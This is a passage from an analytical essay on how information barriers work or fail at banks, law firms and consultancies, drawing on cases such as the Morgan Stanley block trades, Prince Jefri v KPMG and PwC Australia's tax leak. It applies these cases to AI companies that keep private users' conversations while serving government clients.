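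The SEC (2024) found that from at least June 2018 to August 2021, Passi and a subordinate reduced this risk by telling favored investors, including hedge funds, about coming sales. These investors sold the shares short, meaning they sold borrowed shares in the hope of replacing them at a lower price. They then bought shares from Morgan Stanley's block to return to the lender, so the bank had buyers lined up before it bought the block.

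The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2024) describes one of these deals almost minute by minute. At 1:35 pm on March 19, 2019, an investment company emailed Passi to invite bids for a block of shares in Invitation Homes, and thanked him for protecting the confidentiality of their discussion. Passi called a hedge fund manager in London in the same minute. The manager called back, and they discussed the sale for about four minutes. Between 2:10 and 4:03, the hedge fund bet about $22 million against the shares. At 4:18, Morgan Stanley bid for 43 million shares and won. It sold 2.5 million of them to the hedge fund and made about $3.4 million on the block.

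Bidders normally set their price as a discount from the day's closing price, so each one-cent drop in the closing price would cost the seller of a block that size about $430,000. The shares fell 1.3% that afternoon, although nobody can say how much of that the hedge fund caused.

Morgan Stanley's written policies forbade this conduct, every employee certified compliance once a year, and both men received annual training. In some cases the bank's staff even urged sellers to negotiate privately with Morgan Stanley instead of holding an auction, because they said an auction was more likely to leak.

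InvestmentNews' *Morgan Stanley to pay $249M over block trade probes* reports that the bank said the core of the matter was misconduct by two employees. That doesn't account for the SEC's other finding, which concerned the barrier inside the bank. Passi's desk often asked the bank's stock traders what price a block might fetch. If the sale was registered with the SEC, the desk formally wall-crossed those traders, which barred them from dealing in the shares, but it usually skipped this step for unregistered sales. The stock traders sometimes bet against the same shares while the desk was still negotiating.

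Compliance staff had a chance to catch this when one alert flagged a bet that the stock traders had built up on February 16 and 17, 2021, just before a block sale. The bank reviewed the alert almost a year later and concluded that nobody could have traded on confidential information, because the sale took place after the market had closed. But the desk had been negotiating the sale while the market was open, and those negotiations were confidential too.

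Morgan Stanley gave up $138 million in profits from 28 deals and paid $28 million in interest and an $83 million penalty. It avoided prosecution. Passi, who made a separate deal with prosecutors, paid the SEC $250,000 and accepted bans from the industry.

Excluding interest, the bank paid 1.6 times what it had made on those deals. If all the profit came from leaks, a bank that cared only about money would still expect to gain from leaking unless it thought the chance of being caught was above about 62%. The real threshold is lower, because the bank would have earned some of that money honestly and because scandals also do other harm. But leaks are so hard to prove that it would be surprising if regulators caught most of them.

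### Making leaks less profitable

The Volcker Rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act, reduces what a bank can gain from a leak. It bans banking groups from short-term trading for their own account and limits their stakes in hedge funds and private equity funds. The regulations took effect in April 2014, according to the law firm K&L Gates.

The Volcker Rule's main purpose was to make banks safer, but Tuch expected it to help barriers too, because a bank that trades on a secret keeps the whole profit if it uses its own money but only a fee or a share if it trades for clients. Before the rule, Goldman Sachs's revenue from trading with its own money was $3.7 billion a year, by one estimate. Paul Volcker, the former central banker the rule is named after, told the Senate that he was not naive enough to think barriers could hold against "the pressures to seek maximum profit and personal remuneration".

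The rule has large gaps. Banks may still trade to serve customers or to reduce their own risks, and Lee and colleagues note that it exempts any position held for more than 60 days. It does not cover firms with no bank in the group, and some private equity firms bought the trading units that banks had to sell. The rule also relies partly on the information barriers that Volcker distrusted, because regulators let a bank cite them as evidence that an exempt trade involves no serious conflict of interest.

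A stricter reading of the rule would not have changed the outcome of either enforcement case. Virtu was a trading firm, not a bank. Morgan Stanley's benefit was that its business of buying blocks of shares from clients became safer and more competitive, and the rule was not written to stop that kind of trading.

### Four conditions for a barrier to hold

Evidence from finance supports four conditions for a barrier to hold, although no study has tested them separately. The evidence is weakest for the condition that leaking brings little reward. Currency dealers were apparently still tipping off their own groups' funds four years after the Volcker Rule took effect, though people plausibly leak less when they gain less. An AI company's engineer couldn't make a quick profit by passing a user's conversation to an intelligence agency, but the company might still gain a better relationship with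 a valuable customer. Passi's leaks helped Morgan Stanley for a similar reason.

Someone must also be able to tell when a barrier has failed. Passi's phone calls would have looked like ordinary conversations with a client if the hedge fund hadn't started selling half an hour later. Virtu's alleged failure left no such evidence, because nobody recorded who opened the database. An AI company would detect failures through its access logs, which it would have to keep where the people whose access they record can't alter them.

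Liability without proof of harm matters because even good signals of a leak are often ambiguous. The SEC spent years investigating suspected leaks of customers' orders and brought no charges. It could still penalize Virtu without showing that any trader had misused information. A similar law for AI companies would let a regulator act on shared passwords or missing logs before anyone had traced a conversation to an agency.

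Independent enforcement has the strongest evidence of helping a barrier hold. Leaks in the shekel market seem to have stopped when the SEC began bringing cases, rather than when banks wrote their policies. Morgan Stanley's own reviewers cleared a suspicious trade for a bad reason, and Virtu's customers had no way to check what the firm told them. The SEC could act in these cases partly because it had no stake in the leaked information. An AI company's users would lack that protection if the enforcer belonged to the same government as the agency seeking their conversations.

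## Do ethical screens in law firms protect clients?

A client who thinks a law firm's ethical screen is too weak can ask a judge to take the firm off the case before anything leaks, a remedy that played no part in the banking cases. Judges have therefore looked closely at how firms build screens. They have seldom learned whether a screen leaked, and researchers haven't found out much more.

### How one lawyer's conflict spreads to a firm

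Suppose Maria sues her former employer for unpaid wages. Ben, a junior lawyer at the law firm representing her, learns that she is short of money and would settle for half of what she is claiming. He then takes a job at the firm defending the employer.

Ben can't work on the case at his new firm. Under the traditional American rule, neither can any of his colleagues there, because the rule attributes one lawyer's conflict of interest to the whole firm. The American Bar Association (ABA), whose Model Rules are the template for most states' ethics codes, first officially recognized this idea in 1931, according to *Migratory Lawyers in Private Practice* (Gibbons-White, 1999). The ABA reasoned that partners work too closely together to be treated separately.

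Courts reach this result through two presumptions. If Ben's old and new cases are substantially related, the court presumes that he learned Maria's secrets. It doesn't ask what they were, because she would have to reveal them to protect them. The court also presumes that Ben shared the secrets with his new colleagues. *Typhoid Marys* (Coult 1998) describes how American courts at first refused to hear evidence against this presumption. Many later allowed it, partly because a strict rule could make lawyers with useful experience almost impossible to hire.

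Firms usually rebut the second presumption with a screen. Ben's new firm locks him out of the files and forbids his colleagues to discuss the case with him. If the court accepts the screen, Ben stays off the case but the firm can continue.

The ABA first approved screens in 1975, for lawyers leaving government, because it feared that good graduates would avoid government jobs if private firms couldn't hire them afterwards. It didn't approve screens for lawyers moving between private firms until February 2009, when the new rule "barely passed," according to the Daily Journal's *Lawyers Errant*. The ABA's delegates had postponed a vote in 2008. A rival proposal would have required the former client's consent.

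### What the American rules require

Model Rule 1.0(k) defines a screen as isolating a lawyer from any part in a matter, through timely procedures that are reasonably adequate to protect the information. *The Expansion of Attorney Conflict Screening* (Brocker, 2003) quotes examples from the rule's official comments. The lawyer may promise in writing to stay away from the case's files and from colleagues working on it. The firm may tell those colleagues not to discuss the case with the lawyer, and send everyone periodic reminders.

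Two other rules set further conditions, depending on where the lawyer came from.

| | Lawyer leaving government (Rule 1.11) | Lawyer moving between private firms (Rule 1.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The firm must impose the screen in time | Same |
| Money | The lawyer gets no share of the fee from the case | Same |
| Written notice | To the government agency, so that it can check compliance | To the former client, describing the screen and promising to answer questions about it |
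| Certification | None | The lawyer and a partner certify compliance when the screen ends, and at reasonable intervals if the client asks in writing |

Timing matters because Ben could reveal Maria's position on his first morning. The ban on sharing the fee only slightly reduces his reward for helping, because he can still draw his ordinary salary. North Carolina dropped the ban in 2003 after deciding it was impractical in large firms.

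Notice gives Maria a chance to object. The newer rule for moves between private firms requires much more detailed notice than the rule for former government lawyers (Downey Law Group, 2011). The California Lawyers Association's *Elements of Effective Ethical Screens* (2021) lists notice as one of four required elements, along with timing, a ban on communication and a ban on sharing fees. It adds that a screen's effectiveness still depends on the case.

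A screen can't resolve every conflict of interest. Brocker describes two situations in which North Carolina's rules require the clients' written consent instead of a screen. In the first, a firm represents two current clients whose interests are directly adverse. In the second, a firm opposes a former client in the same dispute it handled for that client, and the lawyer who did the work is still at the firm. Gibbons-White notes that even supporters of screens think they are inadequate for conflicts between current clients.

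These limits matter for AI companies because their private users and government customers are usually both current customers. Most users have no dispute with an intelligence agency. But if an agency were investigating a user, a law firm in the company's position could not represent both of them by relying on a screen alone.

### Screens that judges rejected

New York's rules on lawyers who move between private firms are stricter than the current Model Rules, and they were stricter still until 2025. The state's leading case, *Kassis v. Teachers' Insurance and Annuity Association* (1999), resembles Ben's story. *Can Screens Cure Conflicts in New York?* (Simon, 2002) explains that Charles Arnold, a first-year lawyer, had an important role in Henry Kassis's suit over property damage. He took depositions, attended mediation sessions and often spoke to Kassis. In the middle of the case, the opposing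 firm, which had 26 lawyers, hired him.

Arnold's new firm promised to keep the Kassis file in a partner's office and to give Arnold an office a substantial distance away. It would tell him not to touch the file or discuss the case with anyone at the firm, and his colleagues would not discuss it in front of him.

Two lower courts accepted this screen, but New York's highest court disqualified the firm, without finding that Arnold had shared any information. Because Arnold had worked so extensively on the case, the firm had an especially heavy burden to show that he had learned nothing important, and it had offered little more than assertions. The court therefore called the screen "inconsequential".

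The same court held that a firm must set up a screen even when its new lawyer knows no important secrets, to avoid any appearance of impropriety. New York therefore required screens when there was little to protect, even though it rejected them when the lawyer knew a lot.

Other judges looked more closely at the facts of each case. One New York court accepted a screen around a divorce lawyer who had met the husband once, for an hour or two. The meeting took place six years before the wife approached another lawyer at the same firm, and the firm had no notes of it. In 2002 a federal judge rejected a screen around a lawyer in a firm's 12-lawyer New York office. The firm had set up the screen almost two months after she arrived, and she was working on a different case with one of the people she was supposed to avoid.

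New York relaxed its rule in January 2025. Minkoff, Lockhart and Syracuse (2025), in *Attorney Professional Forum*, explain that firms can now screen most lawyers they hire from other firms. The main exception is for lawsuits in which the new lawyer substantially participated in managing the case or had continuous, substantial authority over decisions. A first-year lawyer such as Arnold might well fall outside that exception. If so, a screen that was inadequate in 1999 could be acceptable today, although nobody has shown that such screens have become less likely to leak.

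Canada's Supreme Court considered the same problem in *MacDonald Estate v. Martin* (1990), after a junior lawyer moved to the opposing firm during a lawsuit. All seven judges agreed to remove the firm from the case, but they disagreed about whether a screen could ever be enough.

Four of the judges would presume that lawyers in a firm share secrets unless clear and convincing evidence shows that the firm took all reasonable measures to stop them. They asked whether a reasonably informed member of the public would be satisfied that nobody would use the secrets. The other three would have disqualified the firm whatever measures it took. Justice Cory wrote for them that even a careful barrier "could be breached without anyone but the lawyers involved knowing".

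The majority's test is stricter than the Model Rules because a firm has to convince a skeptical court. It is less strict than *Kassis* because a good enough screen can suffice even when the screened lawyer knows a great deal.

### Prince Jefri and KPMG

The case that most resembles an AI company working for both private users and a state is English. The defendant, KPMG, was an accounting firm, but it conceded that accountants who help with a lawsuit have the same duties of confidentiality as lawyers.

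KPMG had audited the Brunei Investment Agency, which manages the government of Brunei's money, since 1983. Prince Jefri, the Sultan's youngest brother, chaired the agency for many years. Between 1996 and 1998, KPMG also worked for the prince personally in a major lawsuit, under the code name Project Lucy. According to the House of Lords, its forensic accountants interviewed witnesses, searched for documents and suggested ideas for cross-examination. They learned what the prince owned, where it was and which companies held it for him. In all, 168 people at KPMG worked on his affairs, and the firm charged about £4.6 million.

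The lawsuit settled in March 1998, and KPMG finished its last work for the prince in May. By then he had lost the Sultan's favor. In June the government set up a task force to investigate the agency, and in July the agency asked KPMG to trace large sums that had left its funds. This meant looking for assets that the prince might hold, and it could lead to civil or even criminal proceedings against him. KPMG's partners decided there was no conflict of interest because he was no longer a client. They accepted the job, which they called Project Gemma, without telling him or asking for his consent.

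They did set up a barrier, and it was much more elaborate than the screen in *Kassis*:

- KPMG barred anyone who held confidential information from Project Lucy. Eleven of the roughly 50 people on Gemma had worked for the prince before, but KPMG maintained that none of them knew his secrets.
- Most of the work took place in Brunei. The London staff had a room with restricted access, in a different building from the forensic department.
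- Gemma had its own file servers. KPMG deleted Lucy's electronic files from its systems, and its lawyers held the paper ones.
- The lawyers interviewed everyone on Gemma, and all of them swore that they had none of the prince's secrets. Another 146 people who had worked for him confirmed that they had not discussed confidential matters outside their team. The lawyers could not trace 23 others, who had left the firm.

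The prince asked for an injunction to stop Gemma. The first judge granted it, although he accepted that KPMG had "honest intentions", as Accountancy Age's *Online Extra* reported. The Court of Appeal lifted the injunction by two votes to one. The House of Lords unanimously restored it in November 1998 and published its reasons a month later.

Under Lord Millett's test, a former client must first show that the firm holds confidential information that he has not agreed to release, and that it may be relevant to work for someone whose interests oppose his. The firm must then show that there is no risk of the information reaching the people doing that work. The risk has to be real, not "merely fanciful or theoretical", but it does not have to be substantial.

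KPMG argued that a court should tolerate a small risk of disclosure if the firm had taken all reasonable precautions. Lord Millett disagreed, because a firm has a duty to keep a client's secrets, not merely to try to keep them. He adopted the Canadian majority's wording but replaced "all reasonable measures" with "effective measures".

KPMG could not meet this standard, even though the judgment called it "very experienced in the erection and operation of information barriers", according to CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999). Both projects drew on the same forensic department, whose members were used to working together. People also rotated on and off projects, so each team had many more members over time than at any one moment. Lord Millett thought this made accidental disclosures very difficult to prevent. He also objected that KPMG had improvised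 the barrier for this job and was asking the court to rely on sworn statements its staff had made for the case.

The judges did not forbid KPMG to work for the agency altogether. The injunction allowed it to remain the agency's auditor.

### Can an improvised barrier ever be enough?

A few months later another judge, Mr Justice Laddie, had to decide whether *Bolkiah* ruled out every new barrier. In *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999), 659 investors in the Lloyd's insurance market were suing their auditors, Pannell Kerr Forster. The investors had hired accountants from another firm, Robson Rhodes, to help with the suit. Robson Rhodes then announced it was merging with Pannell Kerr Forster.

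Laddie held that the crucial question was "will the barriers work?" If they did, it made no difference when the firm had built them. He read Lord Millett as saying only that established barriers were more likely to work.

He did not make the investors explain how a leak might happen, because nobody can predict how people will make mistakes. But he refused to stop the merger, since most people in the two firms had nothing to do with the lawsuit. He required more separation than the firms had offered. Until the lawsuit was over, the three accountants who had helped the investors could not work on the same premises as anyone involved on the other side or have any professional contact with them, though they could still meet at social events.

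The final order also covered the computer files. Robson Rhodes promised that it had deleted them, including backups, apart from one copy on floppy disks at its lawyers' offices. The investors could send in an independent auditor to check. Robson Rhodes would pay for the inspection if the auditor found a breach, and otherwise the investors would.

This order was much better for the investors than a firm's own assurance. They knew who was on each side of the barrier, could inspect the computer systems, and could return to court if the firm broke its promises. An AI company could give an outside auditor similar access on its users' behalf, although an auditor who confirms that files were deleted still can't tell whether anyone shared information in conversation.

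### How close is the comparison with an AI company?

An AI company's users might fear ending up in the prince's position. He gave KPMG confidential information, and his government then hired the firm for work in which that information would have been useful. KPMG decided, without asking him, that an internal barrier made this acceptable. The House of Lords granted the injunction even though the agency acknowledged that it could not require KPMG to use his secrets. A government customer might similarly promise an AI company not to seek its users' conversations.

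Project Gemma was likely to involve the prince's own assets, so his secrets were plainly relevant to it. By contrast, an intelligence agency that buys an AI model to summarize foreign newspapers has no particular interest in any one user, and most users would fail the first part of Lord Millett's test. A user would have a stronger case if the agency wanted help with an investigation in which her conversations might be evidence.

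KPMG's staff also remembered some of the prince's secrets, and access controls can't restrict what people remember. An AI company's users' conversations are stored on servers, and its engineers haven't memorized them. The company should therefore find it easier to keep those conversations from the staff who serve government clients, provided that it controls who can open them.

In other ways the prince was much better off than an AI company's users. He found out about Gemma while it was still going on, he could afford to sue, and English courts already recognized the duty he was owed. An AI company may owe its users no such duty, and they are unlikely to learn what it is doing for an intelligence agency because much of that work is secret.

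The judgment suggests that an information barrier is more credible if the company sets up permanent, separate teams before it takes on classified work than if it waits for a complaint. Engineers who rotate between consumer products and classified projects would recreate the weakness in KPMG's forensic department.

### What researchers have learned from lawyers

Court cases are a poor guide to everyday practice because they involve only clients who discovered a problem and could afford to go to court. Few researchers have studied screens that were never litigated, although Pizzimenti (1997), in *Screen Verité*, asked whether the rules on screens reflect what happens in law firms.

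The most thorough study is by Susan Shapiro, a sociologist at the American Bar Foundation, who travelled around Illinois to interview lawyers about conflicts of interest. Her book *Tangled Loyalties* presents the research, and *Everests of the Mundane* (Shapiro 2000) describes the method and some of the results. She chose 128 law firms at random from groups defined by size and location, so that the sample would include both small-town practices and large Chicago firms, and 92% took part. The firms were less than 1% of those in the state but employed about a fifth of its lawyers.

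In each firm, Shapiro interviewed whoever was most responsible for handling conflicts, for an average of 75 minutes. She collected more than a hundred accounts of their most difficult conflicts, and only seven depended on a question of law. The rest were mostly about money, angry clients and angry colleagues. One lawyer described having to tell his firm to give up a case that might have brought in $300,000 or $400,000. Another said that if the firm were "absolutely pristine" and followed the academic literature, it would go out of business.

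In one account of careful handling, a company asked a firm to represent it in a pollution dispute and sent documents showing that the firm would have to act against an existing client. The firm turned the case down, put a screen in place, returned the documents and promised never to disclose what it had learned. A few weeks later, the existing client asked the firm to defend it in the same dispute. The firm refused this job too, to protect the company it had turned away, and wouldn't fully explain why, even as the complaint moved up to the client's general counsel.

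Lawyers are probably more willing to tell this kind of story than to admit that they leaked secrets. The high participation rate makes it unlikely that the worst firms avoided the study, but participants may still not have admitted to leaks. The person in charge of conflicts also might not know that two colleagues had discussed a case in a corridor.

In a later article, *If It Ain't Broke*, Shapiro argued that clients may be better protected where firms can use screens without asking for consent. This is plausible, because a firm that will lose a valuable case if it admits to a conflict has a reason not to look for one. Being able to use a screen weakens that reason. However, Shapiro confined her main study to one state to hold the rules constant, so it doesn't directly compare how clients fare under different rules.

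Other research has less to do with leaks. Manzer asked lawyers and law students in the United States and Canada ten questions about whether to accept a client despite a possible conflict, and scored their answers against decisions in real court cases. This tests whether people know when to refuse work, but not whether they keep secrets after accepting it. In Britain, Janine Griffiths-Baker reported the views of prominent lawyers in London's financial district. *Heard it through the Grapevine* (Mcvea, 2000) quotes one of them as saying that if everyone applied the rules on confidential information literally, "the City would grind to a halt". This is useful evidence of how large firms viewed the rules, and it suggests that they did not always follow them literally.

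None of this research estimates how often screens leak. Economists could look for leaks in banks because they had records of trades. If Ben told his new firm that Maria would accept half, the employer's lawyers might simply make a lower offer, and nobody could say what they would have offered otherwise. In principle, a researcher could compare settlements reached after a lawyer joined the opposing firm with those reached after a lawyer joined an uninvolved firm. But many settlements are confidential, and lawyers don't change firms at random.

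Decades of court decisions contain very little information about how well screens perform. Judges usually step in before any leak has happened, and Lord Hope explained in the KPMG case that it may be very difficult to prove afterwards how information got out or who received it. That difficulty is a good reason to judge a barrier by its design.

### Should a client have to accept a screen?

Supporters of screens emphasize that strict rules harm other people. If one new lawyer can disqualify a whole firm, the firm's existing client loses the lawyer she chose and has to pay another to learn the case. Young lawyers who have worked at a large firm become risky to hire. Gibbons-White adds that litigants often try to disqualify the other side's lawyers to cause delay and expense. In the KPMG case, the agency protested that the injunction would disrupt its investigation, and KPMG said that few other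 firms had the skills to replace it.

Supporters can also point to professional discipline. A lawyer who betrays a client can lose the right to practice, which gives him a strong personal reason to keep quiet even if his firm wants him to talk. AI engineers don't face this penalty because they don't need a license to work. A company can fire an engineer who leaks a conversation, but that offers little protection if the company wanted the leak.

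One argument for the ABA's rule was that firms had been screening former government lawyers for decades. Roy Simon, the law professor who wrote about *Kassis*, knew of no such screen that had failed, according to New York Legal Ethics' *ABA's Screening Proposals*. Opponents replied that failed screens stay hidden.

The opponents have the stronger argument, because a clean record is weak evidence when leaks are so hard to detect. As a hypothetical example, if firms set up 1,000 screens and 50 of them leaked, but each leak had only a 1% chance of becoming known, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the leaks ever became known.

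The former client's main objection is that she can't check whether the firm is following the screen. Under the Model Rules she receives a description of the screen and can ask for certificates of compliance, but the screened lawyer and a partner sign them, and their firm profits from the case. An honest lawyer may also give something away without meaning to. An investor in the Robson Rhodes case pointed out that even "an innocent answer, or a silence" might tell the other side something.

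Much of the disagreement is about who should bear a risk that nobody can measure. Under the Model Rules, the former client bears some of it without having agreed to, because the alternative would burden other clients and lawyers. Lord Hope thought the firm should bear it, since the firm can always turn down the new work. His argument seems stronger when the new client is a government. An ordinary litigant who loses her lawyer may struggle to pay for another, but a state can usually afford one. A state can also do far more damage with a private person's secrets than an ordinary litigant can.

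## What happens when a firm advises both the state and private clients?

Large accounting and consulting firms often advise a government while also advising companies that the government taxes or regulates. In one scandal, partners at the accounting firm PwC Australia used confidential plans for new tax rules to win business from companies that the rules targeted. The secrets went from the state to private clients, whereas an AI assistant's user might fear the reverse. But the case is unusually well documented, because official inquiries have published details from inside the firm, including its emails.

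### How the Treasury's plans reached PwC's clients

In 2013 the Australian Treasury invited outside experts to advise it on how to stop multinationals from shifting profits abroad to avoid tax. Peter Collins, who became PwC Australia's head of international tax, joined the group. According to PwC Australia's *Review of Tax Confidentiality Breaches and Related Questions* (2023), he and three other partners signed agreements that December, each personally promising not to disclose what they learned without permission. Collins also advised multinationals on their taxes, so his clients had an interest in what the Treasury was telling him.

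PwC was already marketing its help when the government announced one of the new rules, the Multinational Anti-Avoidance Law, in May 2015. In the week before the announcement, a partner named Paul McNab told potential clients that Collins had been working behind the scenes with the Treasury to design the government's options. As part of the sales pitch, McNab added that confidentiality agreements prevented Collins from discussing the details.

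The clearest leak came that August. The government had published a draft of the law with a start date of January 1, 2016, but some speculated that companies would get more time. On August 5 Collins emailed two internal mailing lists to confirm the January date. The same day, McNab told at least one multinational that January remained likely and that the Treasury was pushing for parliament to pass the law in October. PwC later gave the Australian Senate the names of 63 people who had received at least one email containing confidential information about the law.

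Collins knew he wasn't supposed to share such things. In September he sent another partner details of a separate consultation, with the comment "No need to share this because all supposed to be secret".

In January 2016 McNab emailed Tom Seymour, who ran the tax practice, about PwC's work for clients affected by the law. He wrote that the firm had been "heavily helped by the accuracy of the intelligence" from Collins. Seymour replied with congratulations. PwC found no sign that the email prompted any recipient to ask whether Collins had broken a promise.

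The Senate Finance and Public Administration References Committee's *PwC* (2023) put the firm's income from the first round of this work at A$2.5 million or more, and the tax at risk at A$180 million a year. PwC disputes that its breaches cost Australia any tax. The firm found no evidence that partners had used secrets to design their tax schemes, which appeared to be based on the published draft. Two companies adopted the scheme that the tax office most objected to, and both later replaced it. A senior tax official also told the Senate that Australia had lost no money. If so, the secrets mainly gave PwC a head start in winning clients.

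### Why the leak took years to come out

The tax office found the leak while investigating companies' attempts to avoid the new law. It had noticed these attempts by April 2016, and it used its legal powers to demand documents from the four largest accounting firms. PwC withheld many documents, saying they contained confidential legal advice.

The Senate committee concluded that PwC's legal privilege claims were part of a deliberate cover-up. It cited a court ruling that PwC had wrongly claimed privilege over more than half of about 15,500 documents. PwC Australia accepts that it mishandled some of these claims but denies that it used them to withhold any document showing the leak. The claims hindered the tax office, which found its first hints of a leak only at the end of 2017.

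The tax office then told the Treasury, the victim, that it had general concerns, but secrecy rules prevented it from giving specifics. In February 2018 Collins signed another confidentiality agreement with the Treasury.

The tax office shared selected documents with the federal police in March 2018. About a year later, the two agencies decided there wasn't enough evidence for a formal investigation. In July 2020 the tax office referred Collins to the Tax Practitioners Board, which licenses tax agents. The public learned of the board's findings in January 2023, more than seven years after the August email. That May, a Senate committee published 144 pages of PwC's emails, which revealed how many people had been involved.

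The Treasury took years to learn what had happened, even though it was a powerful client and another part of the government held evidence of the leak. A private person would be much less likely to find out that their AI company had leaked a conversation.

### Which controls failed?

PwC had several controls that should have stopped the leak or caught it early. PwC Australia's own account shows how each one failed.

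| Control | What PwC had | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict-of-interest policy | Partners had to identify conflicts and reduce them | The partners who joined the Treasury's group didn't consult the firm's lawyers or risk staff |
| Confidentiality agreements | Each partner signed a personal promise | PwC kept no central register, so its lawyers and risk staff didn't know about the promises |
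| Duty to speak up | Partners were supposed to report misconduct | Some recipients knew enough to be suspicious but didn't alert the lawyers or risk staff |
| Internal investigation | Lawyers and risk staff questioned Collins in 2017 | They accepted his answer about one email and apparently didn't look for others |
| Oversight by leaders | A chief executive and a governance board | Seymour, by then chief executive, helped direct the response to an investigation of his former department |

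The failed investigation shows why the missing register mattered. When PwC's staff asked Collins about his September 2015 email, he said he hadn't signed a confidentiality agreement for that consultation. This seems to have been true, but he had signed agreements for the Treasury's other consultations. When the tax office raised its concerns in 2019, PwC's risk staff wrongly believed their colleagues had already reviewed his emails thoroughly. They didn't find the agreements until March 2021, when the board's investigation of PwC led the firm to search its email.

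A register would have helped, but people who ignored instructions to keep information confidential might have ignored a register too. The Tax Practitioners Board (2025) found that sharing confidential "intelligence" was widespread in PwC's tax and legal division, despite repeated reminders in the emails not to pass it on.

PwC also had no information barrier around the partners who advised the Treasury. It's hard to see how an ordinary one could have worked, because Collins both advised the Treasury and led the practice that sold advice on the new rules. A barrier would have had to keep him out of one of those jobs, as an ethical screen keeps a lawyer off a case.

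### The sanctions and the sale

The Tax Practitioners Board (2023) announced that it had canceled Collins's registration as a tax agent and banned him from reapplying for two years. It also ordered PwC to train its staff, maintain a register of confidentiality agreements and report on its progress every six months. These penalties were mild, and much of the later damage to the firm came from the emails. Seymour resigned as chief executive within a week of their publication, and PwC put nine partners on leave. In 2025 the board canceled Seymour's registration too and banned him for four years.

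The scandal put PwC's government business at risk. When the board announced its findings, PwC had 188 contracts with the Australian government worth an estimated A$506.7 million, according to the Department of Finance's *Examination of the ethical soundness of PricewaterhouseCoopers Australia* (2025). That is about 200 times the A$2.5 million in fees, although the contracts' value is not profit. A firm that had weighed those figures would presumably have kept the Treasury's secrets, but the partners selling tax advice were under pressure to win clients, and much of the loss would fall on colleagues in other departments.

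PwC first proposed to put a barrier around its federal government work by moving it into a new business with separate staff, executives and a board. It soon chose structural separation instead, and in November 2023 it sold its government consulting practice to the investment firm Allegro Funds, which turned it into a company called Scyne Advisory. PwC agreed not to compete for most government work for five years.

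PwC also agreed not to bid for federal contracts while it reformed itself. That pause ended in July 2025, and in August the government announced that agencies should treat PwC like any other supplier. The Department of Finance's *PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) Australia* (2026), a briefing from early that year, records that the firm had not won a competitive tender since. The department will monitor PwC until June 2027.

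The police reopened the matter in 2023 and later searched two homes and PwC. AFP Acting Commissioner Ian McCartney told the Senate that the police had made significant progress, although the age of the alleged offenses and legal privilege had complicated the investigation. The investigation was still open in early 2026.

### A barrier that people walked around

PwC's failure might suggest that a formal barrier would have solved the problem. KPMG Australia had one, and information crossed it anyway.

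In 2026 KPMG's chairman admitted to parliament that unredacted information about Optus, a phone company, had moved "through an ethical divider" to another team. Claims Journal's *PMG Australia Scandal Widens After It Confirms Optus Data Was Also Misused* (2026) reports that this team was bidding to audit Optus's rival, Telstra. A whistleblower had already alleged the leak, but KPMG called the allegation unsubstantiated after internal and external investigations.

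The firm also admitted that its former chief operating officer had kept printed copies of confidential board papers from Lendlease, a property company, in her locker. Pavithran (2026) reports in *How a confidential data scandal pushed KPMG into a government contract crisis* that the former executive shared the papers with colleagues and repeatedly lied about it. Software that restricts access to files does little to stop people from keeping or sharing printed copies, especially when they are senior executives.

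Governments reacted strongly even though these secrets belonged to private clients and the people who received them were also trying to win private work. By July 2026 KPMG had agreed to stop bidding for new work from the federal government and several states until at least the end of September. KPMG's British firm had lost the Prince Jefri case nearly three decades earlier, partly because it had improvised its barrier. The Australian leaks show that a barrier can also fail when it is an ordinary part of the firm.

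### McKinsey and the opioid makers

The consulting firm McKinsey posed a different problem, because its state and private clients could have competing interests even if its consultants kept every secret.

McKinsey advised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs are safe enough to sell. It also advised makers of opioid painkillers, including Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. In April 2022, an investigation by the House Oversight Committee's Democratic staff found that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked for both the FDA and opioid makers, some at the same time. The FDA had paid McKinsey more than $140 million since 2008.

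The investigators found that McKinsey had not told the FDA about these potential conflicts, although its contracts required it to. But when McKinsey was seeking work from Purdue, its consultants cited their experience with the FDA as a selling point.

McKinsey replied that it had advised the FDA on administrative matters, such as organization and technology, not on regulatory policy or particular drugs. It denied that this work conflicted with its work for Purdue.

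The reply has some merit. The number of shared consultants shows that McKinsey didn't keep its teams apart, but it doesn't show that the FDA's secrets reached Purdue. Still, McKinsey did some of its work for the FDA division that approves drugs and monitors their safety. Even if nobody mentioned OxyContin, advice on how to organize that division could affect how closely it watched Purdue.

In December 2024 McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to settle federal criminal and civil investigations of its work for Purdue Pharma. Most of the case concerned McKinsey's advice on selling more OxyContin, but the settlement also covered a civil allegation that the firm had failed to tell the FDA about its conflicts of interest.

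### When does American procurement law accept a barrier?

US procurement law calls this kind of problem an organizational conflict of interest, meaning that a contractor's other work gives it unfair access to information or biases its judgment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints from companies that lose federal contracts, set out three types of conflict in a 1995 decision involving the insurer Aetna.

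Unequal access to information arises when a company learns something on one government contract that would help it win another. For example, a consultancy might see a rival's confidential prices while helping an agency manage its suppliers. An information barrier, which procurement lawyers call a firewall, can solve this problem by keeping those prices from the people who prepare the consultancy's next bid.

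Biased ground rules arise when a company helps write the requirements for a contract it might later bid for, because it could write them to suit its own products. The usual remedy is to exclude the company from the later competition, since whoever writes the requirements may already know what would benefit the company, even without secrets from the bidding team.

Impaired objectivity arises when a company has to give the government impartial advice on something that affects its own profits. If a consultancy evaluates another division's product, a firewall can stop the two divisions from talking. But the evaluator still knows who makes the product, and both divisions' profits go to the same owners.

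The GAO applied this reasoning in the Aetna case. A consultancy had helped a military health agency evaluate bids, and a company with the same corporate parent was a subcontractor on the winning team. The GAO upheld the complaint. It has since held repeatedly that a firewall between employees does almost nothing to fix impaired objectivity, because the conflict applies to the whole organization.

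The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is more willing to accept a firewall when the concern is access to confidential information. In 2007 Axiom complained that a Lockheed Martin subsidiary would see competitors' confidential information while helping to manage the military's health program. The GAO accepted the subsidiary's plan to limit the conflict, which included a firewall. A trial court later found the plan inadequate, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in 2009, holding that the official in charge had acted within her discretion. A firewall can therefore satisfy the law even if no one has shown that it stops leaks.

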